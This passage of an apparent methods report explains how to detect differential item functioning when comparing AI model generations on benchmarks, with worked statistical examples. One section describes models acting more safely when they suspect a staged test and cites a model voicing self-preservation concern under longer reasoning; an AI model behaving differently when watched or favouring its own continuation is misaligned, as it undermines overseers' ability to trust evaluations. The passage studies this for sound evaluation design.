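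For several other item types, the evidence doesn't support predicting a direction. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same series on items about what other people believe. The reasoning models led on one benchmark, trailed in every pairing on a second and lost most comparisons on a third. On items about the letters in a word, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that thinking hurt one model on a test of palindromes and made almost no difference to another model. The entry for such items should be "no prediction", and any DIF on them is a lead for a later study.

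### Search and code tools

A code tool turns a calculation into a short programming task. Sprague and colleagues found that models did better on symbolic problems when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver than when they worked through the plan in words. They tested models from 2024, but the mechanism is the same now, since a program doesn't drop a digit partway through a long multiplication.

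The item should become easier and distinguish less between strong and weak models, because success now depends on a line of code that most current models can write. In the two-parameter formula, both b and a fall, so the DIF should be non-uniform, with a large advantage for tool users at low θ and a small one at high θ.

A search tool lets a model look facts up instead of remembering them. Accuracy should improve most on rare facts, as it does with reasoning, so the two effects are hard to tell apart in a model that has both. Facts that the model never stored can separate them, because a search engine can find these facts and reasoning recovers few of them. Events from after the model's training are the easiest example.

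Search should help much less when the model already has the text and has to combine different parts of it. *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 multiple-choice questions about AI papers, written so that readers can't answer them by matching keywords. Retrieving passages for the model gave marginal gains at best. The retrieval system had trouble finding the right passages, and the models made poor use of the ones it found. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also did worse than DeepSeek-V3, answering only 26% of the questions correctly compared with 40%. In more than half of the cases where reasoning hurt performance, the model started with the right answer and then changed it.

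A model with search can also find the test itself. If the added items and their answers are online, it may do better on all of them, whatever they measure. A private set of similar items helps evaluators detect this. Patel and colleagues split their benchmark into 615 public and 205 private problems. Before they released any of them, the models' θ on the two parts already differed by a median of 0.13, and by more than about 0.45 in one case in twenty. A model with search would have to show a gap larger than about 0.45 before an evaluator could blame a leak with any confidence.

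### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. A few thousand worked solutions can show the same method many times, but they contain only a small share of the facts the teacher has stored. The student is also usually smaller, so it has less room to store facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95–98%.

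These figures compare small models with large ones, so they are only indirect evidence about students and teachers. Together with the results on thinking, though, they support the prediction that a small student of a reasoning model should do better on multi-step items and worse on rare facts than other models with the same θ. More thinking should not close the gap on rare facts, because it rarely recovers facts the model never stored.

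The prediction depends on the comparison group. One of the two reasoning models Kirichenko and colleagues tested is a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on material from R1. The distilled model is the same size as the original and got most of its facts from it. Compared with the original, it should have no disadvantage on facts and, given Kirichenko and colleagues' results, should abstain less.

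Distilled models may also lose a little on easy items. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Base and non-thinking models averaged 91.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while distilled and thinking models averaged 86.7. Because these averages combine distilled models with thinking models, we can't tell whether distillation or thinking caused the drop. The difference averaged 4.8 points but varied a lot between comparisons, with a spread of 6.3 points around that average.

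### Suspicion of being tested

On tests of disposition, a model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks staged. If they are then more careful, their answers depend on two traits: θ, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and η, the extra care they take when they suspect a test. Newer generations may have more η because they are better at spotting signs of a test or their training data contained more discussion of AI tests.

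Suppose the log-odds of a safe answer are θ on a realistic item and θ + η on an obviously staged one. An older model has θ = 1 and η = 0, and a newer one has θ = 0 and η = 1. Both models answer safely on 73% of staged items, but on realistic items the older model answers safely on 73% and the newer one on 50%.

If an evaluator matches models on an old battery of staged items and then adds realistic ones, the realistic items will show DIF against the newer generation. Dropping them as unfair would be a mistake, because they measure the tendency to refuse better than the staged items do. η is a nuisance dimension in the staged items, which the evaluator used for matching.

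The evaluator can study η by writing a staged and a realistic version of the same request and predicting the difference between them for each generation. This is more direct than counting how often a model voices suspicion. That count does not measure η, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, or be suspicious without writing it down. The effect of suspicion can also have the opposite sign, if a model decides that the scenario is fictional and that helping will do no harm.

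*The Moving Target* audits four lines of open models, each over three generations, using five trust-related benchmarks and 36,000 scored answers. Scores drifted between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would produce. The drift alone can't show whether the models' dispositions changed or only their response to being tested.

Longer reasoning is another possible cause. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern about self-preservation when it reasoned longer. An evaluator who compares a new generation at high effort with an old one at low effort could mistake the effect of longer reasoning for a change in test awareness. If test awareness is the cause, the gap between generations should be larger on staged items than on realistic ones at the same effort.

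### Rating items before anyone sees the responses

These predictions all depend on someone deciding which items need long calculation, rare facts or fine visual detail. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a system for this in *Nature* in 2026, with 18 scales that include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. For each scale, a rubric explains how to judge the level an item demands. The rating uses only the item, so it can't be influenced by which models got it right.

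The ADeLe Team contrasts its scales with factor analysis, which infers traits from the response matrix and so misses any skill that nearly all models of a generation have or nearly all lack. Earlier studies found one, two or three traits in language models, and the team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis of older models would miss a planning skill that only the latest models have, but a rater could still see that an item demands it.

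The ratings predict results reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict the success of 15 models, including four distilled from DeepSeek R1, on tasks that their predictor had not seen. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 73–85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting a gap between groups at equal θ is harder, because general difficulty no longer helps.

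For DIF, an item's demand rating can stand in for a₂, its loading on the extra dimension. If the rating levels are evenly spaced, the shift should then be proportional to the rating. For example, if items with a planning demand of 2 shift by 0.3 in log-odds, items with a demand of 4 should shift by about 0.6. Items that need no planning should not shift, so a large shift on one of them must have another cause.

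Raters need to judge what an item requires and ignore how hard it feels. Kelly and colleagues found that the item types people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The published scales date from early 2025 and cover language tasks, so an evaluator has to write new rubrics for visual detail, how easily a search would find the answer, and how staged a scenario looks.

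The way evaluators choose added items can also create DIF. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it. If such a panel consists of conventional models, some items will be kept because of weaknesses peculiar to those models, and reasoning models will look better on those items than they should. The evaluator should record each item's selection method next to its ratings.

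The predictions in the table below apply when the evaluator matches models on a mixed battery. If a row includes a predicted extra dimension, the items in that row should also correlate with one another among models of equal θ in at least one group.

| Change | Items that should move | Direction at equal θ | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Calculations with intermediate results | Easier | The shift does not grow with the rated number of steps |
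| Reasoning training | Rare facts in free-answer form | Easier than famous facts | Famous facts shift as much, or most of the gain is on facts the models never stored |
| Reasoning training | Counting and locating things in images | Slightly harder, because other items gain more | Visual items gain as much as calculations |
| Reasoning training that rewards only correct answers | Unanswerable questions | Harder | Reasoning models abstain as often as others, or equally rarely when training rewards abstention |
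| Code tool | Long exact calculations | Easier, most of all for weak models | Items without calculation gain as much, or strong models gain most |
| Search tool | Rare or recent facts that one page states | Easier | Questions about combining parts of a supplied text gain as much |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Rare facts; multi-step problems | Facts harder, multi-step problems easier | Both shift the same way, or more thinking closes the gap on facts |
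| More suspicion of tests | Staged and realistic versions of the same request | Staged versions safer than realistic ones | The gap between versions is the same in both generations |

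## Choosing model groups and collecting enough comparable responses

To test these predictions, an evaluator has to sort models into groups and run them all on the same items. This requires deciding what counts as one model. Published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, include both 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the difference to the evaluation harness, the software that builds the prompts and grades the answers.

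A harness that hurts a model's performance equally on every item only lowers its estimated θ. But if the evaluator used the harness only for the old generation and it misreads the answer format of the added items, those items will favour the new generation at equal θ because of a software fault.

### The test taker as a configuration

The test taker should be a complete configuration: the trained weights, tools, prompt, reasoning effort and sampling settings, which include the temperature (how randomly the model picks each word) and the limit on output length. If any of these changes, the results belong in a new row of the response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same model gets different scores on the same items under the "complete" and "instruct" prompt formats. Batzner and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs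 when different companies serve them.

The groups should differ only in the feature that defines them. If the focal group is reasoning models, neither group should have tools, and the output limit should be long enough for reasoning models to finish. Graders usually mark unfinished answers wrong, so a tight limit would hurt reasoning models most on long calculations, where reasoning should help most.

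Some settings affect how items correlate with one another, and those correlations are the main evidence for an extra dimension. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines three causes of such correlations: shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters. When the small model Llama-3.2-1B guesses on a multiple-choice item, it picks A an estimated 90% of the time. For such a model, items whose correct answer is A will look related even if they have nothing else in common. Evaluators can avoid this by rotating the order of the options and using a fresh seed for each attempt.

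### Overlapping, secret and hidden groups

A distilled model is often also a reasoning model because its teacher was one. Suppose 16 of 20 reasoning models are distilled, but only 4 of 20 other models are. Suppose also that an added item about a rare fact is harder for distilled models by 1 in log-odds, and that reasoning training doesn't affect its difficulty. A simple comparison of reasoning models with the others will still show DIF of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against reasoning models.

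The evaluator can separate the effects of reasoning and distillation by estimating them together, which amounts to comparing reasoning models with others separately among distilled and undistilled models. Only 8 of the 40 models are either undistilled reasoning models or distilled models without reasoning, so the standard error of the reasoning effect rises by about a quarter. If all the reasoning models were distilled and none of the others were, no analysis could separate the two effects.

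Crossing the labels also produces several small groups. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning Across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* offers a suitable method, which compares every pair of groups and shrinks small differences towards zero, so no single group has to serve as the baseline.

Testing each label separately also produces tests that are not independent, because the same models appear in several of them. In *Beg to DIFfer*, An and Kim (2025) correct for this with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst simulates many response matrices without DIF, runs the whole set of tests on each one, and adjusts the significance threshold until false alarms occur at the intended rate.

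Evaluators sometimes don't know which label applies to a model, because developers often keep their training methods secret. They can usually tell whether a model reasons before answering, but may be unable to tell whether it learned from another model's output. The safest approach is to label such models "unknown", leave them out of the main analysis, and then repeat the analysis with them in each group in turn. If a flag depends on which group they are in, the evidence for it is weak.

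When many features are known but the right grouping isn't, a Rasch tree can search for one. *FairTree* (2026) describes the result as a decision tree whose branches contain test takers with different item parameters. A tree might split models by reasoning training and then split only the reasoning models by size.

Latent-class methods look for groups without using any labels. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, give each test taker a probability of belonging to each of several unobserved classes. Their model estimates the classes and the DIF together, so the analyst doesn't have to choose anchor items beforehand. The model is for ordered ratings, such as a refusal graded from 1 to 5, and extends a 2024 model for right-or-wrong items.

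Without anchor items, the zero point of θ is as arbitrary here as it is with known groups. If one class does better on every item, a higher average θ for that class and DIF across the whole test explain the data equally well. Wallin and Huang choose between these explanations by penalising the total size of the DIF effects, which favours the one in which few items have DIF. They warn that the method may still flag only a few items when DIF is widespread, and that analysts should treat such a result with caution.

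They also say the classes need outside validation before anyone interprets them. A class that does better on 12 planning items could consist of models that saw leaked answers or models that plan better, so a latent-class analysis can find a group worth investigating but can't show whether the difference is DIF or a new dimension.

These methods also need many test takers. *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, a simulation study of latent-class models for right-or-wrong items, used samples of 100 to 5,000. Many benchmarks have results for fewer than 100 AI models.

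### Related models

A long list of models may contain little independent information if many of them are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further, or merges, which combine the weights of several models. Ten fine-tunes of one base model share most of what the base learned, including its quirks on particular items.

Suppose a group contains 60 models, ten from each of six base models. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two models from the same base on an item, after accounting for θ. The number of unrelated models that would give the same precision is

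effective number = 60 / (1 + (10 − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the effective number of models is 21. The standard error of a 50% success rate is then 10.8 percentage points, but an analysis that treats the models as unrelated gives 6.5. If both groups have this structure, a DIF test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% will have an actual rate of about 24%, so it will flag about 14 of 60 added items even if none has DIF.

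The problem is worse when one base model dominates. If 40 of the 60 models come from one base and the other 20 are unrelated, the effective number is below 10. Keeping only five of the 40 raises it to almost 22, so the evaluator gets a more precise average by discarding 35 models. Keeping one model per base would give 21.

Zheng and Yang (2026) use a cap of this kind in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, which studies DIF between five families of open models, such as Qwen and Llama. They keep at most five models per owner (the person or company that uploaded the model) in each family. They also put all of an owner's models in the same half of the data, then choose items using one half and score the models in the other. A random split would put closely related models from one owner in both halves, and a quirk of that owner's training would look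 like a replicated finding. The item differences they found between families partly replicated across owners.

Splitting by owner still leaves some dependence between the halves, because owners in different halves can fine-tune the same base model and its quirks will then appear in both. That is reasonable when the groups are model families, since the base model is part of what defines a family. An evaluator who compares reasoning models with others should keep all descendants of a base model in the same half, and preferably leave out merges with parents in both halves. Zheng and Yang tried excluding merged, distilled and other derived models by name, but an evaluator who studies distillation can't do that without removing the focal group.

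Different configurations of the same weights are even more closely related. The version of JailbreakBench in Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, which records whether models resist attempts to get harmful answers, has 18 rows, but they come from only four models under five attack methods. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses six chatbots, two generations from each of three developers. With groups this small, evaluators should repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time and report any flag that disappears.

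### When no old model is as good as the new ones

Matching models on ability works only if the groups' abilities overlap, and the abilities of neighbouring generations may not. In the hypothetical example below, every new model outscores every old one on the old battery. Two analysts use the old models' results to predict how models with higher scores should do on an added item.

| Score on old battery | Old models' success on added item | New models' success on added item | First analyst's prediction | Second analyst's prediction |
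|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | no models | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 40% | no models | 40% | 40% |
| 85% | no models | 65% | 58% | 65% |
| 95% | no models | 88% | 69% | 88% |

The first analyst assumes that the log-odds of success rise linearly with the percentage score, and concludes that the item favours new models by 7 to 19 points. The second uses the log-odds of the score instead, and finds no DIF. Both curves fit the old models perfectly. Only an old model that scored 85% or a new one that scored 70% could show which analyst is right, and there are no such models. Software for item response theory will still produce a DIF estimate and a standard error, but both depend on the assumed curve being correct where one group has no data.

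If the two generations' scores don't overlap, the evaluator needs to run different models on the whole battery, such as the smallest models of the new generation and the largest of the old one. Adding items won't create overlap. If the overlap is partial, the main estimate should use only models in the overlapping range. Reducing a new model's reasoning effort can also lower its score, but in a study of reasoning training, this changes the feature being studied.

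Published results can lack overlap in both models and items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU and 72 from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The newer models have higher accuracy despite taking the harder test. Because the two groups answered different items, the data can't separate the effect of the models on accuracy from the effect of the items.

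Saturated items, which nearly every model solves, make matching less precise. Many of the MMLU-Pro items in that analysis were very easy for the newer models. An item with a = 1.5 and b = −1 gives 23 times as much information about a model at θ = −1 as about one at θ = 2. With 500 such items, the standard error of θ is 0.06 at θ = −1 and 0.29 at θ = 2.

Imprecise estimates of θ can create false DIF. Suppose the standard error is 0.29 in both groups, θ has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, and the new models' average is 1 higher. When an old and a new model have the same estimated θ, the old model's estimate is more likely to be too high. The new model's true θ will be about 0.25 higher on average, so an added item with a = 1 and no DIF will appear to favour new models by about 0.25 in log-odds. The evaluator should therefore check how precise the estimates are at the level of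 θ where the groups overlap, since they can be imprecise there even when the battery's average precision is good.

### How many models and attempts

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well standard item response theory software works on AI data. Their simulated response matrices covered 18,000 conditions and three item response models, with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six widely used benchmarks. Because they had simulated the data, they could compare the software's estimates with the true values.

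They compared four ways of fitting item response models. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, averages over each test taker's possible abilities while estimating the item parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters. Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation, and the software library *py-irt* (2022) uses it because the classical method scales badly to large data. The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate the test takers' abilities and the item parameters together. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used such a network on 12 AI models and 11 benchmarks.

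Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or when abilities aren't normally distributed. Both conditions are likely in a DIF study of AI generations, because the groups are small and combining an old generation with a much stronger new one gives an ability distribution with two peaks. DIF analysis also relies on item parameters for each group, so each estimate uses even fewer models than it would if all the models were analyzed together.

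The minimum number of models depends on the items, the abilities and the software. An evaluator can check whether the planned number is enough by simulating data with that many models and the planned number of items, first without DIF to count false alarms, and then with a known amount of DIF to count misses.

The table gives rough estimates of the smallest DIF, in log-odds, that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time on an item of medium difficulty. The estimates assume that the models are unrelated, that their θ values are known, and that model-specific effects on each item have a standard deviation of 0.5.

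| Models in each group | One attempt per item | Twenty attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 120 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The planning item discussed earlier had DIF of 0.72 when reasoning models' lead in planning was 1.5. Detecting that DIF takes about 120 models in each group with one attempt per item, or 20 models in each group with 20 attempts. Repeated attempts are much easier to collect than responses from another hundred unrelated models, but they only average out the luck in a model's answers, not its quirks on particular items. If those quirks have a standard deviation of 1, the smallest DIF that 20 models per group with 20 attempts can detect is about 1.0, and further attempts hardly help.

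### What to record and where to find data

Other researchers can repeat the analysis only if they know how each cell of the matrix came about. Batzner and colleagues' reporting format covers most of what they need: who ran the test, which company or software served the model, the generation settings, the tools and how the scoring worked. If a setting is unknown, the record says so instead of filling in a default. For a DIF study, the evaluator should also record:

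- the base model, any known teacher model and the evidence for each group label
- the reasoning effort and output limit, and whether the model reached the limit
- the date of each run, since developers can change a model without changing its name
- every attempt separately, with its seed if the provider allows one
- the wording of each item, the reason for adding it and the version of the grader
- whether an empty cell means that nobody ran the item, the run crashed or the model refused

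Refusals need particular care because they usually count as wrong answers on a capability test. A more cautious generation may therefore seem less able on items about chemistry or computer security.

Public data are useful for planning a study and trying out the methods. OpenEval, the repository that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, an average of about 67 responses per item. Each dataset in it covers 11 to 252 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's torch_measure collection lists 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full item-by-item results. Batzner and colleagues' repository covers 22,235 models, but item-level results are optional, so many entries contain only overall scores.

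Evaluators who need the largest numbers of models can use RouterEval, the source of Zheng and Yang's data. Its complete matrices for their five benchmarks each contain between 1,823 and 5,000 models. Keeping only one model per owner in each family leaves 204 to 673, all from five families of open models.

Data on dispositions are harder to find. Stanford AIMS Lab has the prompts but no model responses for several well-known safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* offers a dataset covering 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Its analysis could predict the models' performance from only 1–3% of the questions and detect when a developer had changed a model without announcing it.

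None of these sources can include responses to an evaluator's own new items, so the evaluator has to run both generations of models on them. Older models from commercial providers may no longer be available. Open models are safer as a long-term reference group, because anyone who keeps the weights can run them again whenever the evaluator adds items.

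## Measuring whether an added item favours one group at equal ability

Once old and new models have answered the same items, the evaluator can test the added items for DIF one at a time. Each test compares models of equal ability, so the evaluator first needs a measure of ability that works the same way for both groups.

### Matching and anchor items

The simplest measure of ability is the number of items a model gets right. Under the Rasch model, there is good reason to include the item under test in this total. If no item has DIF, two models with the same total have exactly the same chance of having solved any one item in it, whichever group they belong to. Leaving the item out prevents it from affecting its own matching score, but the chances are then no longer equal, because the remaining score is only an imprecise measure of θ. Imprecise matching creates false DIF in favour of the stronger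 group. This effect can matter on a test of 20 items but hardly matters with 500.

The other items in the score are the anchors. For the evaluator with 60 added items, the obvious anchors are the 500 old ones, but responses alone can't prove that they are free of DIF. Under the Rasch model, with all loadings equal to 1, the log-odds of success are θ − b. If the evaluator adds 1 to the θ of every reasoning model and to every b for that group, all the log-odds stay the same, so every possible response matrix is as likely as before.

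The responses therefore show only how items differ from one another. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that the data identify the relative difficulty of two items but not the difficulty of either one. They define DIF for pairs of items. For items 1 and 2, the quantity to test is

(b₁ − b₂ among reasoning models) − (b₁ − b₂ among conventional models)

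Any constant added to all the difficulties in a group cancels out. But as with the pupils' three arithmetic items, a pair with DIF doesn't show which of its two items changed.

### When most of the items have shifted

Suppose a test has ten items, and six of them are one logit (one unit of log-odds) easier for reasoning models at equal θ. The other four are equally hard for both groups at equal θ. Of the 45 pairs of items, 24 combine a shifted item with an unshifted one and show DIF of one logit. The other 21 show none. The evaluator can see that the items form two clusters, but has to choose anchor items to say which cluster shifted.

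| Anchors | Apparent change in difficulty, six shifted items | Apparent change, four unshifted items | Error in reasoning models' average θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four unshifted items | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The six shifted items | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The average of all ten | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. An evaluator who assumes that most items are unbiased will choose the second row, flag the four items that work properly, and overestimate the reasoning models' ability by one logit. One who anchors on the average will find DIF in all ten items.

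Real tests can be just as sensitive to which item fixes the scale. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), using an exam's first item for this made almost every other item appear to differ between the two groups.

With AI models, leaks into training data could shift most of a test's items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark built from a tutorial website that the top models had trained on. Its scores are stable and pass every check of internal consistency, but they measure memory. Old items have had longer to leak than added ones, and reasoning models tend to be newer. Suppose leaks make all 500 old items half a logit easier for reasoning models, while no model has trained on the 60 added items. If the evaluator uses the old items as the anchor, the added items will look half a logit harder for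 reasoning models, and the evaluator may discard the only items that leaks haven't affected.

The usual diagnostics won't reveal this. Humphry and Montuoro point out in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* that the total score fixes the ability estimate in the Rasch model, so a shift common to the whole test is absorbed into θ. They suggest estimating ability from all the items and then searching for DIF in subsets that correspond to components of the trait. An evaluator who did this with planning items and factual items could see whether one subset had shifted relative to the other, but not which one had shifted.

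Reasoning training is a treatment that developers apply to a model, so research on treatments in schools is useful here. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) separates a treatment's effect on the trait, which is impact, from its effects on particular items, which are DIF. Impact should carry over to other items that measure the same trait, so the evaluator with ten items could write ten more to the same definition of the trait, without copying the format or wording of the originals. If reasoning models also have the one-logit advantage on most of the new items, it is more likely to reflect real ability. If the advantage disappears, the six original items were probably the ones with DIF.

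### Letting the data choose the anchors

In *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2024) call DIF detection without anchors ill-posed unless the analyst adds an assumption. The usual assumption is that few items have DIF.

Iterative purification is the oldest way to use it. The analyst matches models on all the items, tests each item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, and repeats until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Briggs describes a version that keeps flagged items in the test but gives each group its own parameters for them and recalculates θ.

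Purification works well if the 500 old items are clean and all 60 added items are one logit easier for reasoning models. The average shift over the 560 items is 60/560 = 0.11 logits, so on the first pass the old items look 0.11 harder for reasoning models and the added ones look 0.89 easier. The evaluator flags the added items, matches on the old ones alone, and gets the right answer on the second pass. The same procedure fails on the ten-item test, where the first pass makes the six biased items look 0.4 easier and the four good ones look 0.6 harder. An evaluator who flags shifts larger than 0.5 removes the four good items from the matching set, and on the second pass they look a full logit harder.

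Purification also makes p-values unreliable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchors and test the items, but the p-values ignore the uncertainty in the choice of anchors. When several items have DIF, some can also hide the DIF in others or make items without DIF appear to have it.

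Robust scaling avoids the cycle of flagging and removing. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, presents a method that needs no anchors chosen in advance. The analyst fits the item parameters in each group and estimates the constant that separates the two scales, giving less weight to items far from the rest. The software package *aiDIF* uses Halpin's method with bi-square weights:

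weight = (1 − (distance/cutoff)²)²

Items beyond the cutoff get zero weight. With a cutoff of 0.6 logits, an item 0.3 logits from the centre has a weight of 0.56, and an item one logit away has a weight of zero. The 60 shifted items would therefore not affect the scale that the 500 old items set. In the ten-item test, the six items would set the scale and the other four would get zero weight.

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. The method shifts one group's scale until the DIF is as unequal as possible across items, with many items near zero and a few far from it. On the ten-item test, the index is 0.6 when the six items are the anchors and 0.4 when the four are, so this method also picks the six.

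Chen and colleagues instead choose the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects. They prove that this gives valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item if the true DIF effects are the ones with the smallest sum, which they are when enough items are free of DIF. In the ten-item test, the sum is 4 when anchoring on the six items and 6 when anchoring on the four, so the method wrongly anchors on the six.

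The outcome also depends on the direction of the DIF and on the items' loadings. If three of the six items were one logit easier for reasoning models and three were one logit harder, the sum would be smallest at the true scale, even though most items had DIF. If instead all six were easier and had a loading of 1, while the four clean items had a loading of 2, moving to the wrong scale would create DIF of two logits on each clean item, for a sum of 8, and the method would choose correctly. The method is in danger of choosing the wrong scale when a large set of items all shift the same way, as they would after an improvement in reasoning or a leak.

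None of these methods can replace outside information about the anchors. The evaluator should choose the anchors before seeing the results, using each item's demand ratings and history, and include some private items that no developer could have trained on. Running the analysis with two different anchor sets also helps. If an added item favours reasoning models with one set and conventional models with the other, the evidence that it has DIF is weak.

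### A worked Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the most common DIF test that needs no item response model. The evaluator sorts models into ability bands and compares the groups' odds of success within each band. In this example, 50 conventional and 40 reasoning models each attempt an added item once.

| Ability band | Conventional, right | Conventional, wrong | Reasoning, right | Reasoning, wrong | All models |
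|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 36 |
| High | 8 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 26 |

Overall, 75% of reasoning models and 48% of conventional models solve the item. Some of that gap is impact, because more of the reasoning models are in the high band. To compare models within bands, call the four counts in a row A, B, C and D, from left to right, and the row total N. The common odds ratio is

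α = sum of (A × D / N) ÷ sum of (B × C / N)

The numerator is 24/28 + 40/36 + 16/26 = 2.58, and the denominator is 56/28 + 120/36 + 28/26 = 6.41. Dividing gives α = 0.40. At equal ability, the conventional models' odds of success are about 0.40 times the reasoning models' odds, so the item favours reasoning models.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind many admissions tests, converts the ratio to a scale that is symmetric around zero:

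delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

For this item, delta is about 2.1, and a positive delta means that the item favours the focal group. By the thresholds Briggs gives, DIF is negligible if delta is within 1 of zero, moderate between 1 and 1.5, and large beyond 1.5, so this item's DIF is well into the large range.

The significance test compares the number of conventional models that solved the item with the number expected if it had no DIF. In the low band, 10 of 28 models solved it, so the 20 conventional models should account for 20 × 10/28 = 7.1 of those successes. The middle and high bands give 12.2 and 8.5, for a total of 27.8. The actual number is 24. The variance in each band is

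(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (N²(N − 1))

and adds up to 4.37 over the three bands. The chi-square statistic, with the usual correction of half a success for working with whole numbers, is

(|24 − 27.83| − 0.5)² / 4.37 = 2.5

The p-value is about .11, so a difference this big would appear in about one in nine such tests of an item without DIF. The 95% confidence interval for delta runs from about −0.1 to 4.4, so the true DIF could be anywhere from zero to very large. The evaluator needs more models or, if the quirks of individual models are small, more attempts.

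The bands are also coarse. Reasoning models make up a larger share of each higher band, so within a band the reasoning models are probably nearer the top. Part of the apparent DIF may therefore be impact that the matching did not remove. Narrower bands would help, but with 90 models, many bands would contain only one group. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the Mantel-Haenszel test gave no estimate for about 32% of item-language combinations because bands were sparse or empty.

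### Logistic regression, SIBTEST and the likelihood-ratio test

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. On the earlier item, one group leads at θ = 1 and trails by the same margin at θ = −1, so α is exactly 1 if each group has equal numbers at both levels.

Logistic regression can detect this. The evaluator fits

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

where S is the matching score and G is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for the others. Uniform DIF appears as β₂, the difference between groups at a fixed score. Non-uniform DIF appears as β₃, the change in that difference as the score rises. To test for each, the evaluator fits the formula with S alone, adds G, then adds S × G, and checks how much the fit improves each time. For one item on the mathematics test that Briggs analysed, adding the group improved the fit by a chi-square of 18.5, and adding the interaction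 improved it by 0.002. That item had clear uniform DIF and no sign of the non-uniform kind.

Logistic regression can also include other features of an AI model, such as whether it is distilled. It can test the prediction about code tools too, since β₃ should be negative if the tools help weak models most.

SIBTEST, which Shealy and Stout developed from their theory of nuisance abilities, measures the gap directly in success rates. The evaluator matches models on the anchor items, takes the difference in success at each score, and averages the differences:

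β = sum of p × (reasoning models' average − conventional models' average)

Here p is the share of reasoning models at that score. In the worked example, the gaps in the three bands are 20, 25 and 7.5 percentage points and the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so β is 17 points. The full procedure first adjusts for error in the matching score. It uses each group's average and the reliability of the anchor items to estimate the true score behind each observed score, then compares the groups at the same true score. This adjustment is meant to reduce false DIF caused by imprecise estimates of θ. The basic version can miss DIF that changes direction, so statisticians have developed a crossing version.

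SIBTEST is especially useful for added items because it can test a bundle of them together. Suppose 12 planning items each have the same DIF as the worked item, which is 1.8 standard errors from zero without the half-success correction. The bundle's DIF is then about 6.3 standard errors from zero if the items are otherwise unrelated at equal θ, and about 3.7 if they share an extra dimension that gives them residual correlations of .17. The evaluator would find the DIF in either case, but testing the items individually might flag none of them. The evaluator still can't tell from the bundle result whether the items share a dimension or merely shifted in the same direction.

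The item response likelihood-ratio test compares two versions of a full model. In one version, an item has the same a and b in both groups. In the other, each group has its own a and b. The anchor items keep the same parameters in both groups, and the average and spread of θ can differ between groups. The test statistic is

G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate parameters − log-likelihood with equal parameters)

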